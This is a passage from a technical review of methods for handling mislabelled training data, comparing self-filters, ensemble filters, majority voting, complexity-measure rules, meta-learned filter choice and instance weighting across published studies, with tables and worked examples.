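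Each of the nine learners served as the final learner, first on unfiltered data and then after three kinds of filter. The self-filter used the same learner as detector. The ensemble filter used all nine and removed an example when at least 50%, 70% or 90% of them (five, seven or all nine) misclassified it. The adaptive filter chose a group of detectors for each data set and final learner, starting with none and adding whichever learner raised accuracy most on validation data until no addition helped. Smith and Martinez estimated every accuracy by ten-fold cross-validation, repeated five times with different random divisions.

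The self-filter and the ensemble filter trained their detectors on the whole training set and then applied them to the same examples. Cross-validating the detectors within the training set gave lower final accuracy, often significantly lower. This is surprising, because detectors miss more errors when they are trained on the examples they check. But they also wrongly flag fewer examples, which probably matters more when few labels are wrong.

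### Accuracy with each filter

The table gives average test accuracy in per cent. An arrow marks a result significantly above or below the unfiltered one. The significance test ranks the differences on all the data sets by size to determine whether gains and losses differ by more than chance would explain.

| Final learner | No filter | Self-filter | Adaptive filter | Ensemble filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
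| MLP | 81.74 | 81.72 | 82.38 ↑ | 83.40 ↑ |
| C4.5 | 80.80 | 80.75 | 80.63 | 81.61 ↑ |
| Random forest | 82.28 | 82.14 | 81.87 ↓ | 82.93 ↑ |
| 5-nearest-neighbour | 79.91 | 79.53 | 80.01 | 80.85 ↑ |
| NNge (52 data sets) | 80.62 | 80.30 | 81.32 | 82.18 ↑ |
| LWL | 72.80 | 70.91 ↓ | 73.44 ↑ | 73.48 ↑ |
| Naive Bayes | 76.94 | 75.88 ↓ | 78.48 ↑ | 78.92 ↑ |
| RIPPER (53 data sets) | 80.34 | 79.98 ↓ | 80.41 | 81.25 ↑ |
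| Ridor | 79.90 | 79.02 ↓ | 80.00 | 80.57 ↑ |

The self-filter significantly lowered accuracy for four of the nine learners and significantly raised it for none. With naive Bayes, it lowered accuracy on 38 data sets and raised it on 16. The ensemble filter raised average accuracy for all nine learners, by between 0.65 points (random forest) and 1.98 points (naive Bayes). The gains for random forests and C4.5 were the least statistically significant. Smith and Martinez had expected this because pruning already protects C4.5 against some noise, and a random forest is built from trees.

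Although the adaptive filter could choose detectors to suit the task, its average was lower than the ensemble filter's for every learner, and it made random forests significantly worse. Smith and Martinez suspected overfitting. A search that tries many combinations of detectors will find some that do well on the validation examples by luck.

### Why a self-filter tends to confirm its own learner

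Suppose that 300 of 1,000 patients are ill and that every label is correct. Each patient takes two tests. A test is positive for 70% of the ill patients and 20% of the healthy ones, and within each group the two tests are independent, as naive Bayes assumes. The learner predicts whichever class is more common among patients with the same results:

| Positive tests | Ill | Healthy | Prediction | Ill after self-filter | Healthy after self-filter |
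|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 147 | 28 | ill | 147 | 0 |
| One | 126 | 224 | healthy | 0 | 224 |
| None | 27 | 448 | healthy | 0 | 448 |

The self-filter removes all the patients who contradict the learner's rule. There are 181 of them, all correctly labelled, and they include more than half of the ill patients. Naive Bayes, retrained on the remaining 819, makes exactly the same predictions with more confidence. It used to give a patient with one positive test a 36% chance of being ill, and now gives 0%, because no ill patient with one positive test remains in the data.

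On real data, the predictions usually change a little after filtering, because the learner fits a new rule to the remaining examples. But the filter removed only examples that disagreed with the old rule, so there is little reason to expect the new rule to correct the old one's mistakes. If the old rule is wrong about some group of cases, the filter removes the examples that could show this. A different learner may keep them, because it makes different mistakes.

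The results fit this explanation. LWL and naive Bayes were the least accurate of the nine, so they misclassify the most good examples, and their self-filters reduced accuracy the most (by 1.89 and 1.06 points). A random forest fits nearly every label it trains on. Its self-filter checked the same examples it had trained on, so it probably deleted very few of them, and accuracy hardly changed.

Another experiment on much the same data seems to contradict this. Smith, Martinez and Giraud-Carrier reported in *An Instance Level Analysis of Data Complexity* that self-filters significantly helped all of the same nine learners except LWL and naive Bayes. The accuracy of 5-nearest-neighbour rose from 79.03% to 82.34%.

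The difference probably comes from the order of the steps. Smith and colleagues apparently scored every example by cross-validation on the whole data set before dividing it into training and test parts. If so, the models used to filter the training examples had already been trained on the test examples and their labels. If a training example has a close neighbour with the opposite label, and that neighbour later lands in the test set, its label makes the filter more likely to delete the training example. The remaining training data then agree with the test labels better than they should. This would exaggerate the benefit of any filter, especially for nearest-neighbour methods, and 5-nearest-neighbour did gain the most of the nine learners.

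### How much of the ensemble filter's gain is real

The ensemble filter's gains in the 2013 study have a similar weakness, because Smith and Martinez ran the filter with each of the three cut-offs and reported the most accurate result for each data set. They noted that in practice one would choose the cut-off on separate validation data.

The best of three measurements is usually too high, because it is the best partly by luck. If the three cut-offs were equally good, and their measured accuracies varied independently with a standard deviation of one point, the highest would be 0.85 points too high on average. Four of the nine gains in the table are smaller than that. The actual variation may well be less than a point, because the three versions share their test examples and much of their training data. But the comparison still favours the ensemble filter, because the unfiltered learners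 and the self-filters had only one attempt each.

A year later the same researchers ran a stricter comparison. Smith and Martinez (2014), in *Reducing the Effects of Detrimental Instances*, again used 54 data sets, with five of the nine learners as final learners. Each detector now judged only examples that it had not trained on. They split the data ten times at random into two thirds for training and one third for testing, and the ensemble filter used the 50% cut-off throughout. Without added noise, the accuracies were:

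| Final learner | No filter | Ensemble filter | Self-filter | Repeated nearest-neighbour editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5 | 79.31 | 79.55 | 79.34 | 76.83 ↓ |
| 5-nearest-neighbour | 79.37 | 79.40 | 76.99 ↓ | 76.99 ↓ |
| MLP | 81.67 | 81.80 | 81.39 | 78.80 ↓ |
| Random forest | 81.18 | 81.66 | 81.16 | 78.20 ↓ |
| RIPPER | 78.35 | 78.98 | 77.20 | 76.65 ↓ |

All five averages rose slightly with the ensemble filter, but none of the gains was significant. With C4.5, accuracy fell on 25 data sets and rose on 18. Smith and Martinez acknowledged picking the cut-off with the highest test accuracy, which favored the filter. The comparison between the two studies shows that the earlier gains depend on the details of the experiment, but not that the choice of cut-offs produced them. The studies differed in several ways, including how the detectors trained, how much data the learners received and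 some of the data sets.

The last column shows Tomek's repeated version of Wilson's editing, with three neighbours. This method significantly hurt all five learners, by 1.7 to 3.0 points, although Tomek had suggested that edited data would suit any type of classifier. The self-filter's entry for 5-nearest-neighbour is identical to the editing entry, including the number of data sets won and lost, so one may be a copy of the other.

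Other published filters did no better on unaltered data. Smith and Martinez (2014), in *Becoming More Robust to Label Noise with Classifier Diversity*, compared eight filters and two weighting methods with the same five final learners. Of the 50 comparisons against training without noise handling, three showed a significant gain. Chance alone would produce two or three false positives in 50 tests at the 5% level. By the same p-values, 17 showed a significant loss.

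Some of the eight filters lowered accuracy considerably. The simplest form of the standard procedure, with a single nearest-neighbour detector and ten-fold cross-validation, lowered every final learner's accuracy by about six points; C4.5, for example, fell from 79.31% to 73.65%. A filter that relied on a neural network's estimates of the correct labels lowered accuracy by 10 to 13 points. Smith and Martinez remark that people often overlook such harm because most earlier work had tested only a few data sets on which noise handling helps.

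### Letting the nine learners vote

The nine learners can also vote on new cases directly, without filtering. In the 2013 study this vote was right 84.37% of the time, more often than any single learner, filtered or not. The closest was the MLP after the ensemble filter, at 83.40%. The vote was more accurate than this MLP on 33 data sets, less accurate on 20 and tied on one. It was more accurate than each of the other eight filtered learners on at least 39. All nine differences were significant, even though the filtered learners used the best cut-off for each data set.

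Voting also takes less training, because the ensemble filter trains all nine learners as detectors and then trains the final learner on the remaining examples. Filtering leaves a single classifier, though, so a new case needs one prediction instead of nine. In the journal version of the study, *The robustness of majority voting compared to filtering misclassified instances*, Smith and Martinez (2016) concluded that voting significantly outperforms filtering unless the data are very noisy.

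Brodley and Friedl had found the opposite in most of their tests with at least 10% added noise, where one good learner trained on filtered data beat a vote. Their vote had three learners, which may explain much of the difference. In *Becoming More Robust to Label Noise with Classifier Diversity*, Smith and Martinez tested votes of three and nine learners after randomly changing some training labels. The table compares these votes with an MLP trained on data filtered by the ensemble. The MLP was one of the two most accurate single learners on clean data.

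| Added noise | Vote of nine | Vote of three | MLP after ensemble filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.36 | 82.64 | 81.80 |
| 10% | 82.06 | 80.75 | 80.66 |
| 20% | 79.87 | 77.14 | 78.17 |
| 30% | 77.09 | 72.37 | 74.82 |
| 40% | 72.04 | 64.94 | 69.44 |

The vote of three falls behind the filtered network at 20% noise, much as in Brodley and Friedl's experiments. At every noise level, the vote of nine stays ahead of the filtered network and significantly beats the other four learners after ensemble filtering. With more voters, a wrong label that a few of them have fitted is less likely to decide the result. The added errors were completely random, though, which is the kind of noise a vote handles best.

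### Filtering before the vote

In the 2013 study, filtering the voters' training data with the 50% cut-off lowered the vote's accuracy from 84.37% to 83.40%. Choosing the best cut-off for each data set raised it only to 83.62%, and the filtered vote was still less accurate than the unfiltered one on 39 data sets and more accurate on 13. The 0.22-point difference between the two filtered results is some evidence of how much the choice of cut-off can add. If it added as little for the single learners, most of their gains in the 2013 study came from something other than the choice of cut-off.

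Smith and Martinez attribute the fall to a loss of diversity. Voting works because the classifiers make mistakes on different examples, and in Smith and Martinez's view much of this diversity comes from how differently learners treat noisy examples. One learner may fit a noisy example while another ignores it. Once the filter has removed such examples, the nine classifiers are more alike and correct each other less often.

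This is plausible, but their evidence is thin. They built a smaller vote from three of the more similar learners (C4.5, random forest and Ridor), trained it on filtered data and got 82.09%, compared with 83.62% for the filtered vote of nine. That shows that a small vote of similar learners does worse than a larger, more varied one, but not that filtering makes learners more similar. They could have tested this directly by measuring the classifier output difference between the nine learners before and after filtering.

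Lost training data is another possible cause, and the results for the other cut-offs point towards it. By the stated definition, a higher cut-off removes fewer examples, so accuracy should approach the unfiltered 84.37%. Instead it fell to 82.21% at the 70% cut-off and 73.96% at 90%. On a set of spoken vowels, the vote's accuracy fell from 95.54% to 40.14% at the 90% cut-off. Yet Smith and Martinez list no example in that set that over 90% of the learners would misclassify, so the filter should have removed almost nothing.

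The figures make more sense if the cut-off worked in reverse, so that an example stayed only when at least that share of learners classified it correctly. With nine learners, the "90%" filter would then discard any example that even one learner misclassified. If so, the study never tested a very cautious filter before the vote, like the consensus filter that Brodley and Friedl recommend when data are scarce. The 50% cut-off is the same in both readings, because nine learners cannot split evenly, so the fall to 83.40% stands.

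A different kind of filter gave a consistent result. In the 2014 comparison with added noise, Smith and Martinez gave each of the nine voters its own self-filter. This significantly lowered the vote's accuracy on unaltered data (from 83.36% to 82.98%) and at 10% added noise, made no difference at 20%, and significantly raised it at 30% and 40% (from 72.04% to 73.29%).

### Instance hardness and the nine noisiest data sets

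Smith and Martinez wanted to know whether filtering beats voting on data sets that already contain many wrong labels. To estimate how many, they used *instance hardness*, the probability that learners will misclassify a given example. For an example with features x and recorded label y, Smith and colleagues define it as

hardness(x, y) = 1 − (1/m) · Σ pⱼ(y | x), summed over the m learners

Here pⱼ(y | x) is the probability that learner j assigns to the recorded label y after training on other examples. If the learners output only a class, this probability is 1 when learner j predicts y and 0 otherwise, and hardness is the share of learners that misclassify the example. An example that six of nine learners misclassify has a hardness of 0.67.

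Smith and colleagues measured hardness for more than 190,000 examples from 64 data sets by training 28,750 models. All nine learners misclassified 2.3% of the examples, and at least half of the learners misclassified 17.5%. Only 38.3% of the examples were classified correctly every time. Cook, Lalor and Abbasi, in *No Simple Answer to Data Complexity*, found that ranking examples by a model's training loss, a measure of how badly it fits each label as it learns, gives much the same order as methods that need more computation.

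Smith and Martinez counted an example as noisy if its hardness was above 0.9, which required practically all nine learners to reject its label. By this measure, nine of the 54 data sets had more than 10% noisy examples. On those nine, the vote averaged 67.66%. After the ensemble filter, C4.5 reached 68.23% and the MLP 68.04%, while the other seven learners scored below the vote. None of the differences was significant, and it is hard to draw firm conclusions from nine data sets, four of which have fewer than 100 examples.

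A "noisy" example in this sense is one whose label differs from the learners' predictions. A wrong label is only one possible reason for the difference. The contact-lens data are among the nine data sets, with 12.5% suspected noise (three of 24 examples). They list every possible combination of four facts about a patient once, and their documentation describes them as free of noise. A learner that has never seen a combination has to predict its label from similar ones, so all nine learners can be wrong when the correct label is an exception.

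Smith and colleagues found that hardness came mainly from overlap between classes. An example's hardness correlated strongly with the share of its nearest neighbours that belong to another class (a rank correlation of 0.83). Examples from smaller classes were also harder, with an average hardness of 0.41, against 0.16 for examples of the largest class in each data set. In one pair of chess positions that were nearly identical on the other measures of difficulty, the learners misclassified the one from the largest class 24% of the time and the one from a smaller class 49% of the time. Class overlap and class size can make an example hard even when its label is correct.

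The measure is also circular as a test of filtering. The same nine learners determine which examples count as noisy and which ones the ensemble filter removes, so a "noisy" data set is one where their predictions disagree with many of the labels. A labeling error that all nine learn to reproduce would have a hardness near 0.

The amount of suspected noise did not predict where filtering would beat the vote. The data set on primary tumours had the most suspected noise (32.2%), but naive Bayes was the only learner that beat the vote on it after filtering. Every learner beat the vote after filtering on two sets with very little suspected noise, one on defects in software modules (3.3%) and one on days with high or normal ozone levels (0.5%). A separate attempt to use other properties of the data to predict where filtering would beat no filtering also failed. Smith and Martinez concluded that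 some unknown feature of the data must be involved.

On the ozone data, eight of the nine filtered learners scored exactly 97.12%, against 97.01% for the vote. Learners as different as naive Bayes and a neural network would hardly agree to the second decimal unless they all predicted "normal" for every day. On the software data, four of the nine scored exactly 92.56%. On a set of 90 patients recovering from surgery, which had 26.7% suspected noise, all nine scored 71.11%. The filters had probably deleted most examples of the smaller classes, as Brodley and Friedl's majority filter did with the fire days in Victoria. Accuracy rose slightly each time, but a classifier that never predicts high ozone is useless for forecasting it.

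## Predicting from the data whether a filter will help

Filtering sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it on the 54 data sets that Smith and Martinez left unaltered. Sáez, Luengo and Herrera (2013), in *Predicting noise filtering efficacy with data complexity measures for nearest neighbor classification*, tried to predict whether filtering would help a given data set from its *complexity measures*, numbers that describe how hard its classes are to separate.

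### Three complexity measures

They used 11 such measures, three of which are easy to work out for a small example. Suppose ten people take a blood test. The five healthy people score 10, 13, 17, 22 and 30, and the five ill people score 28, 35, 39, 42 and 44.

- *Class overlap* is the part of a feature's range that both classes share. The healthy scores run from 10 to 30 and the ill ones from 28 to 44, so the classes share 2 of the 34 points between the lowest and highest scores, or 0.06. With several features, the measure multiplies their shares.
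- *The share of points on the class boundary* comes from linking all the examples into one network with the shortest possible total length, then counting those linked to an example of the other class. Here each person is linked to the next score up and the next score down. The people with scores 22, 28, 30 and 35 have a link to the other class, which gives 0.4.
- *The nearest-neighbour error* is the share of examples whose closest neighbour belongs to the other class. The people who scored 28 and 30 are each other's closest neighbours, so it is 0.2.

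Now suppose that a clerk records the healthy person who scored 13 as ill. Class overlap rises to 0.5, the boundary share to 0.7 and the nearest-neighbour error to 0.5. In *Effect of label noise in the complexity of classification problems*, Garcia, de Carvalho and Lorena (2015) added label noise to data sets and found that some measures were more sensitive to it than others. They built a filter from two of the most sensitive. But a high value can mean either wrong labels or a difficult problem, because all three numbers would also be high for a blood test that doesn't separate the ill from the healthy very well.

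### Learning when to filter from 800 data sets

Sáez and colleagues built 200 two-class data sets, each with more than 100 examples, by selecting and merging classes from 34 public data sets. They made versions of each with 0%, 5%, 10% and 15% added noise, giving 800 data sets. On each one they trained a one-nearest-neighbour classifier with and without each of eight filters, including Wilson's editing and Brodley and Friedl's ensemble filter. They used a statistical test on 30 test folds to determine whether the filter had improved the classifier's AUC.

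Each data set then became one example in a new classification problem, with its 11 complexity measures as features and whether the filter had helped as the class. C4.5 learned to predict this class separately for each filter. In cross-validation its trees scored between 0.81 and 0.87, depending on the filter. The published figures are consistent with a score that averages the accuracy on data sets where the filter helped and the accuracy on the others, so a tree that always gave the same answer would score 0.5.

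The trees almost always split first on class overlap. The boundary share and the nearest-neighbour error came near the bottom, although the final learner was a nearest-neighbour rule. Sáez and colleagues explain that the same error rate can come from isolated bad examples, which a filter removes safely, or from classes that overlap or lie close together, where a filter may clean up the boundary or delete part of a class.

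A combination of four measures worked about as well as all 11 (0.84 on average, against 0.83), while class overlap alone scored 0.74. Besides class overlap, the four were:

- *spread*, the average distance from an example to the nearest member of its own class, divided by the average distance to the nearest member of the other class
- *feature efficiency*, the largest share of examples that any one feature can assign to a class without ambiguity
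- *sphere count*, the number of single-class spheres needed to cover the data, divided by the number of examples, which is close to 1 when almost every example needs its own sphere

Sáez and colleagues wanted one set of rules for all the filters. They chose the 15 rules learned from a filter that compares neighbouring examples, because those rules best predicted the results of the other seven filters. The table gives the three rules that covered the most data sets and one that usually failed. Its ranges are across those seven filters.

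| Condition | Prediction | Data sets covered | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap above 0.44, sphere count at most 0.985 | filter helps | 34–43% | 94–100% |
| Overlap above 0.44, spread 0.34–0.84, sphere count 0.985–0.996 | filter helps | 11–15% | 91–100% |
| Overlap at most 0.44, spread above 0.42, feature efficiency above 0.10 | filter does not help | 8–23% | 58–86% |
| Overlap above 0.44, spread at most 0.34, sphere count above 0.995 | filter does not help | 3–6% | 0–69% |

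A filter generally helps when the classes overlap a lot. When they overlap little and each class is scattered in small clusters, a filter may delete whole clusters.

### How much the rules add

The rules predicted success much better than failure, and filtering usually succeeded. For the ensemble filter, the published percentages are all multiples of 1/216, so they must describe 216 data sets, probably those where filtering made a significant difference in either direction. Filtering helped on 194 of them, so always predicting "filter helps" would have been right 90% of the time, compared with 87.5% for the rules. The rules were more useful for a variant of Wilson's editing that uses estimated class probabilities. That filter helped on only about two thirds of its data sets, and the rules were right on about 83%. If the ensemble filter made no significant difference on the other 584 data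 sets, its figures leave out the most common outcome.

The cross-validated scores may also be too high. The 200 data sets came from only 34 sources, and each appeared at four noise levels, so the data sets used to test a tree could be near copies of those used to train it. Sáez and colleagues mention no precaution against this, but they also tested the rules on 300 data sets built from ten new sources, with noise levels of up to 25%. Under the rules, 56% of these qualified for filtering. For all eight filters, following the rules gave significantly better results than filtering every data set. The two policies differ only on the other 44%, so not filtering those must usually have been the better choice. This is the strongest evidence for the rules, although Sáez and colleagues did not compare them with never filtering.

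The rules give only limited evidence about wrong labels, because Sáez and colleagues corrupted the features and left the labels unchanged. For each feature, they picked 5%, 10% or 15% of the examples and replaced the value with a random one from the feature's whole range. A corrupted example can land among the other class and mislead a nearest-neighbour classifier much as a wrong label would, but its label is still correct. The random values also directly increase the class overlap. In a class of 200 examples with 10% noise, 20 examples get a random value for each feature, and 20 random values span about 90% of the range on average. The answer to the most important question in the trees may therefore depend partly on whether the experimenters had added noise.

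Sáez and colleagues used only the nearest-neighbour classifier as the final learner, because it is very sensitive to noise. Wilson's analysis showed that editing improves this classifier wherever classes overlap, even if every label is correct. A rule to filter when overlap is high may therefore reflect this learner's weakness more than the quality of the data. Sáez and colleagues also left out data sets in which one class was more than 2.25 times as large as the other, because a filter could delete the whole smaller class. Many real problems, such as detecting fraud or rare diseases, are far less balanced.

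### Nine learners and no added noise

Smith and Martinez tried to find similar rules for their own data. They used eight complexity measures that also work with more than two classes, and eight measures of how hard individual examples are, such as the share of an example's neighbours that belong to other classes. They tried to predict whether filtering would significantly improve accuracy and how much accuracy would change, but neither attempt gave a usable predictor.

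They point out that three quarters of the data sets in the earlier study had at least 5% added noise, which produced many cases where filtering helped. With unaltered data and nine learners, they had few such cases to learn from. This may be the main reason for the failure, but most people deciding whether to filter a real data set are in the same situation.

The amount of suspected noise was no better a guide, as the primary-tumour, software-defect and ozone data showed. Class imbalance may explain why every filtered learner beat the vote on the software-defect and ozone data. If the filtered learners predicted "normal" for every day in the ozone data, normal days must outnumber high-ozone days by more than 30 to 1. The 2013 rules could not have captured an effect of imbalance, because their data sets had nearly balanced classes.

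### Choosing a filter by meta-learning

A related approach assumes that some filter will be used and predicts which one will work best. It is called *meta-learning* because a model learns from the results of other learning experiments. Garcia, Lorena and de Carvalho, in *Noise detection in classification problems*, tested six filters on 90 data sets with random label noise. They made ten versions of each data set at each of four noise levels (5%, 10%, 20% and 40%), for 3,600 in total. They judged each filter by its F1 score, which combines the share of removed examples that were mislabelled with the share of mislabelled examples that the filter found. In the earlier case of 1,000 examples with 50 wrong labels, the single detector has an F1 of 0.29 and the consensus of three has 0.62.

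The best filter depended on the noise level. At low noise, the best filter removed an example when a large share of the trees in a random forest predicted a different label. At high noise, the best was an ensemble whose members vary with the data set. Tomek's "all k-NN" did worst at high noise, and a fixed ensemble of the Brodley and Friedl type did worst at low noise. So these results alone aren't enough to choose a filter if the noise level is unknown. Garcia and colleagues trained models to predict each filter's F1 score from the properties of the data set, and the filter with the highest predicted score usually found more errors than a fixed default.

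They also tried a real case, a map of where an invasive plant, *Hedychium coronarium*, grows in protected areas of the Brazilian state of São Paulo. The recommended filter flagged 59 records, and an ecologist judged 52 of them to be genuine errors. The filter was much more reliable when it flagged records of the plant's presence (45 of 47 were errors) than records of its absence (7 of 12). The ecologist also thought the flagged places were worth monitoring because they were degrading. Deleting these records might help the model but would remove from the data the places that matter most to conservation. The check did not cover errors the filter missed.

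A filter can find wrong labels well without improving the final classifier, so Pio, Rivolli and colleagues (2024), in *Two Meta-learning approaches for noise filter algorithm recommendation*, predicted the final learner's F1 score. They used 358 two-class data sets with 5%, 10% or 20% random label noise, eight filters and four final learners. They kept the 30 noisy versions of each data set together, in either training or testing, so that near copies never appeared in both.

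One of the two methods predicted the F1 score each filter would give and ranked the filters by it. Its best version improved the final learners more than always using the best single filter did, and the truly best filter was among its top three up to 87% of the time. The other method first chose a type of filter and then a filter of that type. It picked the best filter more often (up to 49% of the time) but gave a smaller total gain than always using the same one. The reason seems to be a boosting filter that was the best choice more often than any other filter but also did harm more often, so a method that only tries to pick the best filter will choose it too often. Neither method could choose not to filter, and the noise was never below 5%, so the results don't help someone whose labels may already be good.

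Ali and colleagues used 19 descriptors of each data set to look for the data properties behind such differences. Detectors that rely on predicted probabilities did best on data with many zeros and nearly constant features, while nearest-neighbour detectors did better when classes were unbalanced. These patterns come from eight test data sets, with noise added by changing the labels to which a linear classifier gave the lowest probability. With two classes, flipping such a label usually makes it agree with the classifier's prediction. Real annotators may make different errors, and the patterns may not hold for those errors.

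### Cleaning labels in real tables

Li, Rao and colleagues (2019), in *CleanML*, measured how cleaning several kinds of error, including wrong labels, affects accuracy. They looked for wrong labels with cleanlab, a program that uses predicted probabilities. Only one of their data sets, on clothing, had known labelling errors of its own. They made three versions of each of four others by flipping 5% of the labels in every class, in the largest class or in the smallest class. They trained seven learners on these 13 data sets, with and without cleaning, and repeated each comparison over 20 random splits.

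Cleaning the training labels significantly improved the result in 17 of the 91 comparisons (19%), made it worse in 20 (22%) and made no significant difference in 54 (59%). The test labels had been cleaned with the same program, which should have favoured the models trained on cleaned labels. Li and colleagues summarise the effect of cleaning labels as mostly positive or insignificant because they also count comparisons in which they cleaned only the test labels. Accuracy rose in 75% of those, although cleaning the test labels doesn't improve a model's predictions.

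Label cleaning gave its worst results on the clothing data. Of 14 comparisons, including those that cleaned only the test labels, nine were negative and three positive. The best model after hand correction was significantly better than the best model after automatic cleaning. The automatic program, rather than label correction itself, therefore seems to have been at fault there, though one data set is limited evidence.

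The 2026 study of Google Play apps adds a much larger case with its own label errors. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues found that removing suspect apps from the training data never improved their model. Reversing the labels of apps that all three detectors flagged did not help either, with the AUC going from 0.7941 to 0.7935. Yet the flags were not arbitrary. Among apps removed from the store that two outside security tools also judged harmful, flags occurred at as little as 0.43 times the expected rate. Flagged apps still in the store had gone an average of 580 days without an update, compared with 257 days for the others, and looked much like removed apps.

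The detectors therefore probably found some real errors, but removing them did not help. About 27% of all apps had neighbours that mostly carried the opposite label, so the classes overlap heavily, and the rules of Sáez and colleagues broadly favour filtering in such cases. But those rules describe a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example. The final model here combined many decision trees trained on hundreds of thousands of apps, so one wrong label had much less influence on it, and filtering removed useful examples along with the mislabelled ones.

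## Lowering an example's weight instead of removing it

Neither removing suspect apps nor reversing their labels improved the Google Play model. A milder treatment keeps each suspect example and its label but gives the example less weight in training.

In the earlier case of 1,000 examples, 50 had wrong labels, and a detector that is right 80% of the time flagged 230, of which 190 were correct. Suppose the final learner gives each flagged example a weight of 0.3. The training data then have a total weight of 839, and wrong labels account for 22 of it, or 2.6%, compared with 5% before any treatment and 1.3% if the flagged examples were removed. The false flags lose the equivalent of 133 good examples instead of 190. Giving every flagged example the same reduced weight is therefore only a compromise between removing and keeping them. For weighting to do better than that, the labels most likely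 to be wrong must get the lowest weights, which requires an estimate of how likely each label is to be wrong.

### Weights from clusters

Rebbapragada and Brodley (2007), in *Class Noise Mitigation Through Instance Weighting*, gave each example a probability for every class and used the probability of its recorded label as its weight. Removing and relabelling are special cases of this scheme. Their method does not train a classifier to judge the labels. It groups similar examples and then checks which labels each group contains:

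1. Take two classes, say grassland and cropland, and all the examples labelled as one or the other.
2. Ignore the labels and sort the examples into clusters by their features. The method assumes that each class consists of one or more bell-shaped clouds of points. An algorithm called expectation maximisation (EM) finds the clouds by alternating between two steps: it estimates how likely each example is to belong to each cloud, then refits the clouds to those estimates.
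3. Restore the labels and work out what share of each cluster carries each label.
4. Do the same for every other pair of classes. With L classes, each example takes part in L − 1 clusterings.

Rebbapragada, Mandrake and colleagues (2009), in *Improving Onboard Analysis of Hyperion Images by Filtering Mislabeled Training Data Examples*, give the formula for the probability that example x should have label l:

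P(l | x) = Σ P(θ) · Σ P(l | c, θ) · P(c | x, θ)

The outer sum runs over the L − 1 clusterings θ, which all count equally, so P(θ) = 1/(L − 1). The inner sum runs over the clusters c in one clustering. P(c | x, θ) is the probability that x belongs to cluster c, and P(l | c, θ) is the share of that cluster with label l.

Suppose the classes are grassland, wooded grassland and cropland, and a site is labeled "grassland". In the comparison with wooded grassland, the site belongs with probability 0.9 to a cluster in which 20% of the labels are "grassland", and with probability 0.1 to one in which 80% are. Its score is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. In the comparison with cropland, the site falls in a cluster in which 90% of the labels are "grassland", so its score is 0.90. The site's weight is the average of the two scores, 0.58.

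The method compares classes in pairs because a data set with many classes rarely splits into clusters along class lines. A correctly labelled example that closely resembles one other class can still score well against the rest, which raises its average. But averaging also raises the scores of wrong labels, as the mean probabilities that Rebbapragada and colleagues report for 20% added noise show. "Random" errors could change a label to any other class, while "confusable" errors only swapped classes that an expert considered easy to mix up.

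| Data set | Random errors: wrong labels | Random errors: correct labels | Confusable errors: wrong labels | Confusable errors: correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor scenes | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| Road photographs | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Land cover | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

On the land-cover data, wrong labels between easily confused classes kept an average weight of 0.72, compared with 0.89 for correct labels. The data has eleven classes, so each site takes part in ten clusterings, each comparing its labelled class with one other class. If a grassland site is labelled "wooded grassland", only one of the ten compares wooded grassland with grassland. The other nine compare wooded grassland with classes such as tundra and forest, and there the site groups with the wooded grassland it resembles. If its label scores 0.2 in the grassland clustering and 0.95 in each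 of the other nine, the average is 0.875.

Weights this similar change the data only a little. On the land-cover data, the wrong labels hold about 17% of the total training weight with 20% confusable errors and about 12% with 20% random errors. On the same kind of data at a nominal 20% noise, Brodley and Friedl's majority filter cut the share of corrupted labels from 14.2% to about 3.6%, but it also discarded about a fifth of the good sites.

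Rebbapragada and Brodley nevertheless found that their weights improved accuracy over the original training set and could outperform discarding suspect examples. In *Generating High-Quality Training Data for Automated Land-Cover Mapping* (2008), Rebbapragada, Lomasky and colleagues also found that weighting examples by the confidence in their labels beat a similar method that discarded suspect examples. They used land-cover data from MODIS, a NASA satellite instrument. Both studies compared weighting with a filter built on the same kind of confidence scores, so the results do not show that weighting beats a vote of several detectors.

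### Sulphur on a glacier

The method's probabilities can also serve as a filter, and one project had to use them that way. Rebbapragada and colleagues were working on a classifier for EO-1, a NASA satellite whose software could schedule new images by itself. The classifier had to find sulphur on a glacier in northern Canada, where it may be a sign of microbes. Early versions produced too many false alarms, which would waste images. The training set had 12,029 pixels labelled rock, 9,485 labelled ice and only 235 labelled sulphur.

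At first, very few sulphur pixels scored above 0.6. Their labels could still have been correct, because the score depends on class size. If a cluster holds all 235 sulphur pixels and 500 similar rock pixels, only 32% of its labels are "sulphur", so every correctly labelled sulphur pixel scores 0.32 there. The team had already split the class into bright sulphur (144 pixels) and dark sulphur (91) because the examples formed two groups. That split added a comparison between two classes of similar size, and many pixels then scored above 0.75.

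Their classifier program could not accept weights, so they removed every sulphur pixel that scored below 0.75 and kept 143 of the 235. They trained the classifier with a range of settings and took the median. False alarms fell from 160 to 27 per image on images known to contain no sulphur, and from 982 to 697 on the unlabelled parts of the original images. The F1 score on the labelled pixels barely changed (0.92 to 0.91).

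Rebbapragada and colleagues conclude that the filter made the labels cleaner. But a classifier may predict sulphur less often simply because it was trained on 92 fewer sulphur examples, and they did not compare the filter with randomly removing 92 sulphur pixels.

### Weights from nine learners

In *Reducing the Effects of Detrimental Instances*, Smith and Martinez took the weight from classifiers instead of clusters. They argue that if a label may be wrong, the example should count in proportion to the probability that the label is the true class. In theory, this probability is an average over every possible classifier, with the more plausible ones counting for more. Nobody can compute that, so they replaced it with nine varied learners that count equally:

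weight(x, y) = (number of learners that predict y for x) / 9

Nine learners each predict the label of x by ten-fold cross-validation. The weight of x is the fraction of them that predict its recorded label, which is one minus the vote-counting version of instance hardness. It can take ten values from 0 to 1.

How the weight affects training depends on the final learner. A neural network compares its output with the target and adjusts its internal numbers in proportion to the error. Smith and Martinez multiply that error by the weight, so an example with a weight of 2/9 changes the network 2/9 as much as it would at full weight. A random forest grows each tree from a random sample of the data, and the weight sets the chance that the sample includes the example. C4.5 and RIPPER normally choose their questions and rules by counting examples. With weighting, they add up the weights instead, so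 nine examples with a weight of 1/9 count as one.

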